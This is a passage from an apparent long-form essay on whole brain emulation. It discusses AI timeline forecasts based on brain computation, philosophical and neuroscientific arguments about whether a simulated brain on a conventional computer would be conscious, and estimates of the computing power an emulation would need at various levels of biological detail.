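But short instructions can be very hard to understand. Scientists had already sequenced the human genome when Kurzweil wrote, and they still can't tell from it how a given synapse learns. The genome also leaves out what happens to a brain after conception. Identical twins start with the same 25 million bytes but form different memories, so Kurzweil's argument doesn't answer Edelman's point about variation. Kurzweil accepted that even a perfect simulation of a brain would do nothing until somebody trained it.

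Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But mathematicians had already defined exactly what that program had to calculate, whereas much of the work in neuroscience is finding out what the program should calculate.

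AI Impacts criticizes Allen and Greaves for not measuring how fast brain science is moving or how far it has to go, so even slow progress might be enough by 2045. The same criticism applies to Kurzweil, whose measurements track computers and algorithms, not brain science. Allen and Greaves's argument has aged worst on creating intelligence from scratch, which has progressed much faster than they expected.

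### Dating AI by the brain's computation

Even without understanding the brain, a forecaster could use the amount of computation it performs as a rough guide to how much a machine will need. The most careful attempt is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution, rather than brain emulation.

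Cotra estimated how much computation would be available to train an AI system in each future year:

effective computation = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

She then compared this with several guesses, which she called biological anchors, about how much computation the training would require. A low anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The highest was the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, more than 10⁴⁰ operations. Others started from the computing power of a brain and varied the length of the tasks the system had to learn. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that Cotra set aside a 10 percent probability that all her anchors were much too low. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute, reports that she arrived at a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031,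 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about the technology, thought the whole method was worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they know little about how the other two will change. The computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, so at some point the rising supply will meet it, but nobody can say when without a graph of the requirement.

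Yudkowsky illustrated this with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. They also use computation differently, so he thought comparing their operations per second was equally pointless. In an imaginary conversation with Moravec set in 1988, he added that such a comparison would imply that the supercomputers of the day should have been closer to matching a spider's vision and agility than they were.

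Defenders of Cotra's report replied that its estimate was meant more as a rough upper limit than a precise date. They argued that if training a very large network can produce AI at all, enough computation will eventually do it, and a better method could only make it happen sooner.

Yudkowsky agrees with Allen and Greaves that knowledge matters more than hardware, but he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. If AI requires a new idea, someone might think of it next year.

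His objection is also weaker for emulation than for AI in general. An AI designer can use any computation that works, but an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own process. The computation that brain cells perform is therefore directly relevant to how much computing power an emulation needs, once somebody has decided which details to include. Yudkowsky could imagine that an uploaded person would require a detailed simulation of neurotransmitters, though he thought it absurd to suppose that intelligence in general would.

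### A brain's lifetime of computation

Artificial neural networks offer a partial test of the dispute. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a brain performs 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. At that rate, a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations, because 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds. GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, a tenth of the brain's total. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times the brain's total.

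GPT-4 could write essays and pass professional exams, but it couldn't do most of what a 30-year-old can do at work over a week, so a prediction of human-level AI at exactly 10²⁴ operations would have been wrong. But machines with broad abilities did appear within a factor of about 20 of that figure, and Cotra's anchors spanned more than 15 orders of magnitude. That is closer than Yudkowsky's 20-watt comparison would suggest, although one success could easily be luck.

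The comparison also depends on the estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it performs 10¹³, as Moravec once thought, its 30-year total is 10²², which GPT-3's training had already exceeded. If it performs 10¹⁸, the total is 10²⁷, or 50 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

Yudkowsky was right that human brains and large language models use computation very differently. Large language models train on trillions of words. A person who hears or reads 25,000 words a day takes in fewer than 300 million by the age of 30, thousands of times less. The person's brain also uses much of its computation for seeing, moving and staying alive, which a language model never has to do.

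*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) helps to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms by comparing Cotra's assumptions with a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Cotra was roughly right about spending and the falling price of computation. But effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, while her assumptions and those of a similar 2023 model implied about 3.6-fold. The actual growth came from using 3.6 times as much computation each year and from algorithms becoming 3.0 times as efficient each year.

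Most of the error was in the forecast of how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had assumed a rate of about 30 percent a year. Her main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, and she assumed a slower rate to be cautious. Progress at the frontier of AI was much faster than on this relatively easy task. Over five years, algorithms become about four times as efficient if they improve by 30 percent a year, and about 240 times as efficient if they improve threefold a year. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

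Critics who said hardware alone couldn't determine the date can reasonably cite this as support, since knowledge contributed nearly as much as computing power and was the main reason the forecast was wrong. But the knowledge came faster than expected, through steady, measurable improvement. According to the 2026 review, no revolution of the kind Yudkowsky expected has yet occurred. The biggest change it identifies, which it describes as too small to count, came around 2024, when developers began letting models do more computing before they answered.

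Computing power also contributed to the better algorithms, as Moravec would have expected, because researchers find them by running experiments on large computers. Faster machines won't necessarily reveal how a synapse works, because neuroscientists need experiments on real brains, whereas AI researchers can test an idea entirely on a computer.

### Why success on tasks doesn't settle the matter

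The efficiency gains that sped up AI development do little to reduce the computation that brain emulation needs. An AI developer who finds a method that gets the same answers with a third of the operations can adopt it, but someone emulating a brain can only look for faster ways to solve the same equations.

A successful language model doesn't reveal the brain's rules either. Developers train these models mainly with backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce it. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

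AI could still help indirectly by analysing recordings or suggesting experiments. This might weaken the complexity brake, which Allen and Greaves blamed partly on the limits of human understanding. But AI can't analyse measurements that nobody has taken, and some may be impossible to take. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, raises the possibility that fully explaining even immediate behaviour would require recording a large fraction of the brain's neurons individually and simultaneously.

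Awareness is a separate question. Bernard Baars, who proposed the global workspace theory of consciousness, said in Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* that conscious computing is "a hypothesis without a shred of evidence". Edelman thought that evidence could come from conversation. He told Kruglinski that scientists should question a machine without revealing what they were testing, and keep changing the test. If the machine passed every time, they could be fairly confident that it was conscious. That seemed reasonable in 2009, when no machine could have learned the answers from human writing. Today's language models are trained on millions of people's descriptions of pain, colour and boredom, so they could give convincing answers whether or not they had experienced anything.

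## The case that a conventional computer would not be aware

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that even a perfect emulation of a person on a conventional computer would feel nothing. It would describe the smell of coffee, complain of a headache and insist that it was conscious, but these reports would be false. If they are right, brain emulation on conventional computers cannot produce human-level awareness, even if the engineering succeeds.

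These critics reject computational functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes functionalism as the view that a mental state is defined by its pattern of causal relations. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. Computational functionalists add that the right computation is enough to produce such a state. This is probably the most common view among computer scientists. Applying it to a simulated brain assumes that a computer can in principle calculate what the brain does, that somebody can build such a computer in practice, and that the simulation preserves whatever organisation the mind depends on. The dispute about awareness is over the third assumption.

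*Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes two different reasons for denying that a conventional computer would be aware. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, whether or not the system is alive, while biological naturalists think it depends on life.

### Integrated information theory

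The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. It starts from experience and works out what a physical system would need in order to have it, whereas most theories of consciousness look for the brain activity that accompanies experience. The paper *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to a hypothesis that Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998.

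*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) sets out the current version of the theory, which begins with the fact that experience exists and adds five properties that every experience supposedly has. Tononi calls these starting points axioms and matches each with a physical requirement.

| Axiom | Claim about experience | Requirement for a physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | It can affect things and be affected |
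| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for whoever has it | It affects itself, not just the outside world |
| Information | It is this experience and not another | Its present state makes particular past and future states more likely |
| Integration | It is a single whole | Every way of cutting it in two changes its causal powers |
| Exclusion | It has definite limits | Only the most integrated set of parts counts |
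| Composition | It has a structure, such as a blue book beside a cup | Its parts have causal powers, alone and in combination |

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, illustrate the integration axiom with the word HONEYMOON in the middle of a blank page. Seeing it is a single experience, not an experience of HONEY plus a separate experience of MOON. Exclusion, another axiom, is less clear. Barrett and colleagues consider it a reasonable assumption, but not obvious from introspection. Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody has proved the axioms lead to only one set of physical requirements.

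A pair of switches shows roughly how the theory measures integration. At every tick of a clock, switch A copies B's previous position and B copies A's. Anyone who knows both positions can predict both at the next tick, which is two bits of information. Cutting the wire from A to B and letting B flip at random leaves only A predictable, which removes one bit. Cutting the other wire also removes one bit. Every cut removes information, so the pair is integrated.

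Now suppose that each switch copies its own last position instead. Both are still predictable, but separating them makes neither less so, so their integrated information is zero. It is also zero if B copies A while A takes its position from outside the pair. IIT tests each direction separately, and blocking signals from B to A changes nothing because there aren't any. For the same reason, a network whose signals only move forwards has zero integrated information, however large or capable it is.

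The real formulas compare the probabilities of past and future states, but they also measure the damage done by the least damaging cut. The result is called system integrated information. In principle, a researcher would calculate it for every set of parts, and among sets that overlap, only the one with the highest value, called a complex, would be conscious. Two people in conversation form a system with some integrated information, but each brain has far more by itself, so there are two minds and no third one made of both. Another quantity, Φ ("phi"), adds up the integrated information within a complex and gives its amount of consciousness.

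The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but people who lose most of it become unsteady and slur their speech without seeming any less conscious. Drawing on IIT, Tononi and Koch attribute this to the cerebellum's structure. It consists of small modules that work largely independently, whereas areas of the cortex constantly influence one another.

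The theory also inspired a medical test. A doctor stimulates the cortex with a magnetic pulse and records the electrical response through the scalp. In a conscious person, the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or follows a simple, repetitive pattern. Researchers summarise how widespread and varied the response is in a number called the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which helps doctors assess patients with brain injuries.

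However, PCI is only a stand-in for the theory's quantities, and Barrett and colleagues think the results fit other theories too. They distinguish "weak" IIT, which treats integration as a marker of consciousness in certain experiments, from "strong" IIT, which equates consciousness with the theory's quantities in any physical system. The medical evidence supports weak IIT, but the conclusion that computers can't be conscious requires strong IIT.

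### The chip and the program

A computer simulates a neuron by switching transistors on and off. Integrated information theory (IIT) applies to that physical activity, not to the simulated neuron. Tononi and Koch compare consciousness to mass, which bends space and time. A simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer, and in their view a simulated brain doesn't produce experience either.

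The computer is a physical object, so it could still be conscious in its own right. Tononi and Koch suspect that an ordinary computer would break up into many tiny complexes, partly because each circuit element connects to only a few others. They conclude that it would experience "next to nothing", even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, 2024) checked this reasoning on a system small enough to analyse. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarises the example. Four logic gates (P, Q, R and S) form an integrated system, and a simple computer made of 117 logic gates simulates them. It is a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory as data, so loading different data makes the same circuits simulate a different system.

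The four gates form a single complex with integrated information above zero. The computer does everything they do, but its integrated information as a whole is zero. Some of its parts, such as the memory registers and the clock, score above zero, but their causal structures are trivial and stay the same whatever the computer is simulating. According to IIT, then, loading a different program would change the machine's behavior but not its experience, if it has any.

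An ordinary computer scores zero because its clock drives the other circuits, but they don't drive the clock. Blocking signals from those circuits to the clock therefore changes nothing, and one such cut is enough to make the whole system's score zero.

Findlay and colleagues show that their conclusion doesn't depend on what the simulated system does, and *Only what exists can cause* extends it to systems of any size. But nobody has calculated Φ for a real chip. The calculation requires dividing matter into separate parts and time into separate steps, and Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ isn't well defined for any real physical system. The claim about a supercomputer simulating a brain is therefore an extrapolation from a very small, idealised machine.

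A functionalist can also dispute which parts of the computer count. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree that matching outputs is not enough and that the relevant structure must physically exist in the machine. But they count a memory cell as a real part if changing its contents changes later events in the right way. For example, altering the stored voltage of one simulated neuron changes how the simulated neurons connected to it fire. Under their conditions, this could be the causal structure that matters, whereas IIT's rules divide the computer into registers and clocks.

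Koch told ACM News that even simulating the brain's complete biology would not make a conventional chip conscious, according to Futurism's *Neuroscientist*. In his view, an AI on such a chip "will still not be conscious like a human brain", however intelligently it behaves. In his summary of a CBMM talk, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, he adds that human-level consciousness requires neuromorphic computers.

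Neuromorphic hardware might escape the problem because its physical layout can resemble a brain's. If every artificial neuron has its own circuit, wired to and from thousands of others, the brain's feedback loops exist in the silicon as well as in the program. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a person. But not every neuromorphic chip works this way. Intel's Loihi updates many model neurons in turn on shared digital circuits, which makes it more like the 117-gate computer. *Only what exists can cause* leaves the question of neuromorphic machines open.

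### Objections to IIT

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that integrated information theory (IIT) counts the wrong things as conscious. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he argues that Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, should be large only for systems that seem conscious. But a simple circuit that corrects errors in data, with the kind of code that protects music on a scratched CD, would have a higher Φ than a human brain if it were big enough.

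According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi replied by defending what he called "the conscious grid". He accepts that a plain grid of logic gates could be conscious, and thinks that grid-like connections in the brain explain why vision feels spread out in space. So under IIT, a sufficiently large grid would be vividly conscious while a perfect emulation of a person would not. Tononi can fairly say that intuition is a poor guide to unfamiliar machines, but if so, nobody should rely on the intuition that a simulation can't be conscious either.

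Adrien Doerig and colleagues published another objection, the unfolding argument, in 2019. It starts from the fact, which IIT's supporters accept, that for any network with feedback loops there is a feed-forward network that produces the same outputs from the same inputs over any fixed number of steps.

Kanai and Ma describe a machine with an input u and two memory registers, x and y, which each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, the new x is the old y, and the new y is 1 if the old x and u differ and 0 if they match. This machine overwrites the same two registers at each step, while an unfolded version uses a new pair of components, so it needs 2,002 components to cover the starting state and 1,000 steps. Both versions produce the same outputs, but the unfolded one is feed-forward, meaning that no signal returns to an earlier component, so its integrated information is zero. *From the Phenomenology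 to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, an account of the 2014 version of IIT, compares a similar pair and calls the feed-forward system a "zombie".

Nobody will build an unfolded person, because at one step per millisecond it would need 86 trillion neurons for each second of life. Doerig and colleagues used the idea to make a point about evidence. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report, by speaking or pressing a button. An unfolded person would give the same reports as the original, so no such experiment could show that one was conscious and the other wasn't. Doerig and colleagues concluded that IIT is either false or untestable.

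The unfolding argument proves less than it seems to, because equal outputs don't imply equal mechanisms. Kanai and Ma point out that the looped and unfolded machines respond differently when someone interferes with their internal workings. Holding y fixed means changing one register in the looped machine, but every copy of y in the unfolded one. The argument would also count against any other theory in which internal organisation matters, including the kind of functionalism that makes emulation more promising than imitation.

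In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They complained that news reports had presented it as a leading and well-tested theory when experiments had not tested its central claims. They also worried about its implications for coma patients, animals and abortion. Even some who doubted the theory, including the philosopher David Chalmers, thought "pseudoscience" was too strong a word. The letter shows that many specialists would not accept IIT as a reason to rule out conscious computers, though it doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

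The signatories were reacting to early results from an unusually careful experiment, which Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The workspace theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing an important part. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance which results would count against each. The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images such as faces and letters.

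IIT predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while an image was visible, but they did not. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, but the researchers did not find one. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither central prediction was fully confirmed. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since described another test of the two theories, in monkeys and mice, in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

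Such experiments provide little evidence about whether computers could be aware. Even if the results had confirmed every IIT prediction they tested, they would have shown which parts of a living brain support vision, and a functionalist could have accepted that.

### The biological case

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that we should no more expect a simulated mind to think or feel than we expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us wet. He was attacking what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" (quoted in Hildt, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*).

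Searle also considered a simulated brain. He imagined a man who speaks no Chinese operating a huge system of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows instructions for opening and closing the valves, and the correct Chinese answers come out. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes would copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding. He allowed that something other than a brain might have this power, but only because of its physical nature, not because of a program.

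Functionalists reply that the ignorance of the man in Searle's Chinese room is irrelevant, because he is only one part of the system, and no single neuron understands Chinese either. They also think the storm is a bad comparison, because a simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. Kanai and Ma argue that critics have to identify the property that a simulated brain lacks. Calling it a simulation isn't enough, since simulated water can hold up a virtual body even though the computer stays dry. Searle's example doesn't show whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like addition.

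Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, proposes that a conventional computer would not be aware because it is not alive. On his version of biological naturalism, only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and a living system need not be made of carbon.

Engineers deliberately separated software from hardware in computers, so the same program gives the same result on different machines. Seth argues that evolution had no reason to separate them in brains. For example, neurons signal with nitric oxide, which passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Besides carrying messages, some spikes also seem to protect a neuron from harmful by-products of its own metabolism.

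Seth also argues from energy use. A computer must use power to keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1. The brain is so efficient that it probably doesn't work this way. If it computes at all, its computations may depend on the particular tissue that performs them and end when that tissue dies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls this "mortal computation".

Many of these examples make emulation harder but do not rule it out in principle. A programmer can store the concentration of nitric oxide at each point in the model and calculate how it spreads, without detecting any real gas. Seth objects that digital simulations of continuous processes are usually inexact, but Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

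A programmer can't add life so easily. A real neuron must burn fuel and constantly rebuild itself or it dies, whereas the numbers that describe a simulated neuron persist without this upkeep. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that simulated metabolism differs physically from real metabolism, but points out that this alone doesn't show that consciousness needs the real thing. Seth acknowledges that his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trends, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

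Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed a compromise in 2025, which they call biological computationalism. They accept that the brain computes, but argue that it does so differently from a digital computer. It combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous ones, such as changing voltages and spreading chemicals. Processes at small and large scales continually affect each other, and the brain's limited energy supply shapes how it works. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that the brain has no separate algorithm that a programmer could extract and run elsewhere. A conscious machine might need a new kind of physical hardware, though not necessarily living tissue.

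Part of Milinkovic and Aru's argument, that the brain's scales are inseparable, can be tested without settling anything about consciousness. If they are right, the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom hope for doesn't exist, and a model that leaves out the finer scales should behave wrongly. If such a model behaved like a person for years, Milinkovic and Aru would have to explain why the missing details mattered to experience but not to behaviour.

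### Replacing neurons one by one

Chalmers developed the best-known argument for the functionalist side in the 1990s. He holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) distinguishes having the same organisation from merely matching inputs and outputs, because the parts inside must also affect one another in the same way.

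Suppose that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips until her whole brain is silicon. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron would have, so her behaviour never changes. If silicon can't support experience, hers must have disappeared during the replacement. If it disappeared all at once, a single neuron out of 86 billion made the difference between a full inner life and none.

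Otherwise, her experience would fade. Halfway through, a bright red bus might look pale pink to her, while she sincerely described it as bright red. She would be attentive, rational and healthy, yet wrong about almost everything she was experiencing. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers finds this "fading qualia" story hard to believe and thinks it far more likely that her experience would stay the same.

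Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument is about the kind of experience rather than its strength. The surgeons build a silicon copy of part of her visual system, leave the original in place and install a switch between them. If the silicon copy made red things look blue, the bus would change colour for her each time the switch was flicked. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain, so she would never remark on the change or even pause. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe.

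The argument needs a further step to cover a conventional computer, because replacing each neuron with its own chip produces a silicon brain with the original wiring, which IIT's supporters already accept could be conscious. In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers imagined tiny demons doing the work of the neurons. One demon takes over its neighbour's job, and then another's, until a single demon does everything and keeps a written record of each neuron's state. This is much closer to a processor with a separate memory. The behaviour still doesn't change, and it's still hard to say when experience would have faded. A supporter of IIT would answer that it faded as the physical feedback loops disappeared, however strange that seems.

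Ned Block makes the most damaging objection, which is that the thought experiment begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, replacing the material would change it. Seth adds that a person might not notice such a change. The chips are designed to preserve the brain's functions, including noticing, in the sense of forming a belief and reporting it. The woman could not report a change even if there were one, so her silence is not evidence that her experience stayed the same.

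Chalmers can reply that a rational person making such a complete error would be unlike anything in psychology. Some people with damage to the visual cortex are blind but insist that they can see, but they usually have other impairments that help explain the mistake, and the woman has none. This is a good reason to find fading qualia surprising, but it doesn't prove that they can't happen, and IIT implies that they would happen in the case of the single demon.

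Other critics doubt that the chips could exist. Seth cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that no silicon part could reproduce all of a neuron's effects, including those on its chemistry and electric fields. Without an exact replacement, the woman's behaviour would change, and the argument assumes that it stays the same. This is a serious problem for implanting chips in a living brain, but a smaller one for an emulation, which replaces the surrounding chemistry too.

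As *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out, much of the brain's computation is unconscious, and functionalists, like everyone else, cannot yet explain why only some of it feels like something. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan used versions of the replacement story to criticise IIT's supporters, but he did not endorse functionalism.

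Seth's book *Being You*, as recounted in Lundh's (2026) review, opens with a scientist offering to replace your brain with a machine that is its equal in every way, so that nobody could tell the difference from outside. You might even live forever, but the scientist can't guarantee that you would be conscious. A committed functionalist who trusted the engineering should be willing to accept the offer.

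### What could count as evidence

An emulation of a person would say that it was aware whether functionalism, IIT or biological naturalism was true. Its report would still be better evidence of awareness than a language model's, because it would come from the same internal steps as a person's. A functionalist could believe the emulation for much the same reason that people believe one another. Supporters of IIT would not, since they think those steps must also take place in the right kind of physical system.

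Doctors face a milder version of this problem. *Consciousness in the Brain* notes that some patients who show no response are conscious. Doctors can use PCI with them because researchers first checked it on people whose state they knew. An emulation could be tested in two ways, and the results would differ. If the copy is accurate, a simulated pulse to the simulated cortex would produce the rich response of a waking brain. If an engineer instead disturbed the actual chips and recorded their currents, the response would depend on the processor's design. Only with a theory of consciousness could we determine which result matters.

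Another method is to look for the right internal features. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) recommends checking AI systems in detail against the best-supported neuroscientific theories of consciousness. This makes sense for a language model, whose conversation is a poor guide to what happens inside it. But an accurate emulation would have almost any functional feature drawn from these theories, because the brain has it. The paper also assumes computational functionalism, so a close match would not persuade anyone who rejects that view.

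Supporters of IIT would rather calculate the integrated information of the hardware. To show that a machine as a whole scores zero, they need to find only one way of dividing it that does no damage, but to give it a positive score, they must find the division that does the least damage. Even 117 gates can be divided into two groups in about 8 × 10³⁴ ways. If someone did manage the calculation for a supercomputer, only people who already accepted the theory would find the result convincing.

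Experimenters could also try a test suggested by Tononi and Koch, which is to attach a neuromorphic circuit to a person's brain and see whether their experience changes when the circuit becomes part of the main complex. Surgeons could instead replace a piece of visual cortex with a conventional chip and ask the person whether part of the scene is missing. But the objection to Chalmers applies here too. If the chip sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, the person will report normal vision whether or not part of their visual experience is missing. If the report changes, the chip was not a perfect replacement.

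Evidence about the brain itself is more likely to be informative. Seth describes measures of "informational closure", which test whether knowing the fine details of a system improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour. It doesn't in a properly working computer, where knowing a transistor's exact voltage doesn't help a programmer predict what the program will do next. If neuroscientists found the same for networks of neurons, Milinkovic and Aru's argument would be much weaker, and so would some of Seth's. If details of metabolism and electric fields kept improving the predictions, a digital emulation would be harder to build and its awareness would be more doubtful.

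A failed emulation could also be informative. Engineers might build one entirely from measurements of neurons, without adjusting it to sound human, and find that it could do arithmetic and recognise faces but could not understand talk of how things feel. This would suggest that they had left out whatever makes people talk about experience. An emulation that talked about its feelings just as the original person did would be much weaker evidence, because Koch also expects an emulation to talk that way.

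## How much computation a simulated human brain needs

People who agree that an accurate emulation would be aware still disagree about how large a computer it would need. Published estimates run from about 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Almost all of this range comes from different decisions about what to calculate inside each neuron, rather than disagreement about how many neurons a brain has.

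### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala presented at their 2007 workshop. Moving down the scale, a model tracks smaller and smaller things. These are their estimates for a human brain running at normal speed:

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing, as in classic AI | Unknown | Unknown |
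| 2. Brain regions | Connections among about 100,000 regions | Unknown | 0.00003 |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual neurons, spikes and the state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
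| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The different states of proteins that have joined together | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those complexes are | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random motion of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Unknown | Unknown |

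Each computing figure is roughly the number of things in the model, times the operations needed to update one of them, times the updates per second. At level 3, 10¹³ connections each need one operation, 100 times a second, which makes 10¹⁵ operations per second. At level 6, 10¹⁶ compartments contain 100 chemicals each, and every concentration takes 1,000 operations to update, 10,000 times a second, which makes 10²⁵. Sandberg and Bostrom call the figures debatable, and their inputs for level 4 give 10¹⁹, not the 10¹⁸ they list.

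The range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ therefore covers levels 3 to 9. The low end is irrelevant to emulation as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues define it, because a level 3 model has no individual neurons. They consider it unrealistic to emulate even one neuron at level 10 for a useful length of time, because simulations that follow individual atoms typically cover less than a millionth of a second.

The range that most of the workshop's experts favoured is levels 4 to 6 on this scale. Even within it, the requirement rises ten-million-fold.

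### The cheapest emulation

The cheapest model that could meet the minimal standard is a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of one such neuron at 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. For 86 billion neurons, the total is:

86 × 10⁹ neurons × 4 FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

86 × 10⁹ neurons × 40 FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

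This leaves out the synapses. Suppose there are 10¹⁴ of them and updating one takes 10 FLOP, as Sandberg and Bostrom assume at level 4. Updating every synapse every millisecond then requires 10¹⁴ × 10 × 1,000 = 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, hundreds of times more than the neurons require.

Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. Recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus often show average firing rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, so a typical synapse receives no spike in most of the 1,000 milliseconds. If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and the average rate is one spike per second, the synapses need 10¹⁴ × 10 × 1 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With the same simulated biology, the total for the whole brain falls from about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to between 1 × 10¹⁵ and 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

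In simple models, a program can skip the milliseconds without a spike, even though the current from each spike rises and fades gradually. These currents add together, so the program can keep one running total for each neuron and let that total fade, instead of following 1,000 separate currents.

The same trick doesn't save much computation on the neurons. In principle, a program can calculate exactly what an integrate-and-fire neuron will do until its next input and jump to that moment. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that jumping is no faster in a densely connected network. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets an input every tenth of a millisecond on average, which is about as often as an ordinary program would update it.

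Updating synapses only on demand also requires the program to track which spikes are due where, and the method saves less computation as neurons fire more often. Zanichelli and colleagues still expect it to cut the computation for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, but most GPU software for brain models doesn't yet support it well.

### A more detailed neuron

For a moderately complex case, Zanichelli and colleagues model each neuron as five compartments. Each compartment follows the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 after experiments on the giant axon of a squid. These equations calculate the spike from the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels, whereas simpler models register a spike when the voltage crosses a threshold.

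Simulating one Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, so a neuron modeled with five compartments takes about 6,000 FLOP per millisecond, or 6 million FLOP/s. Simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain in real time would then take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

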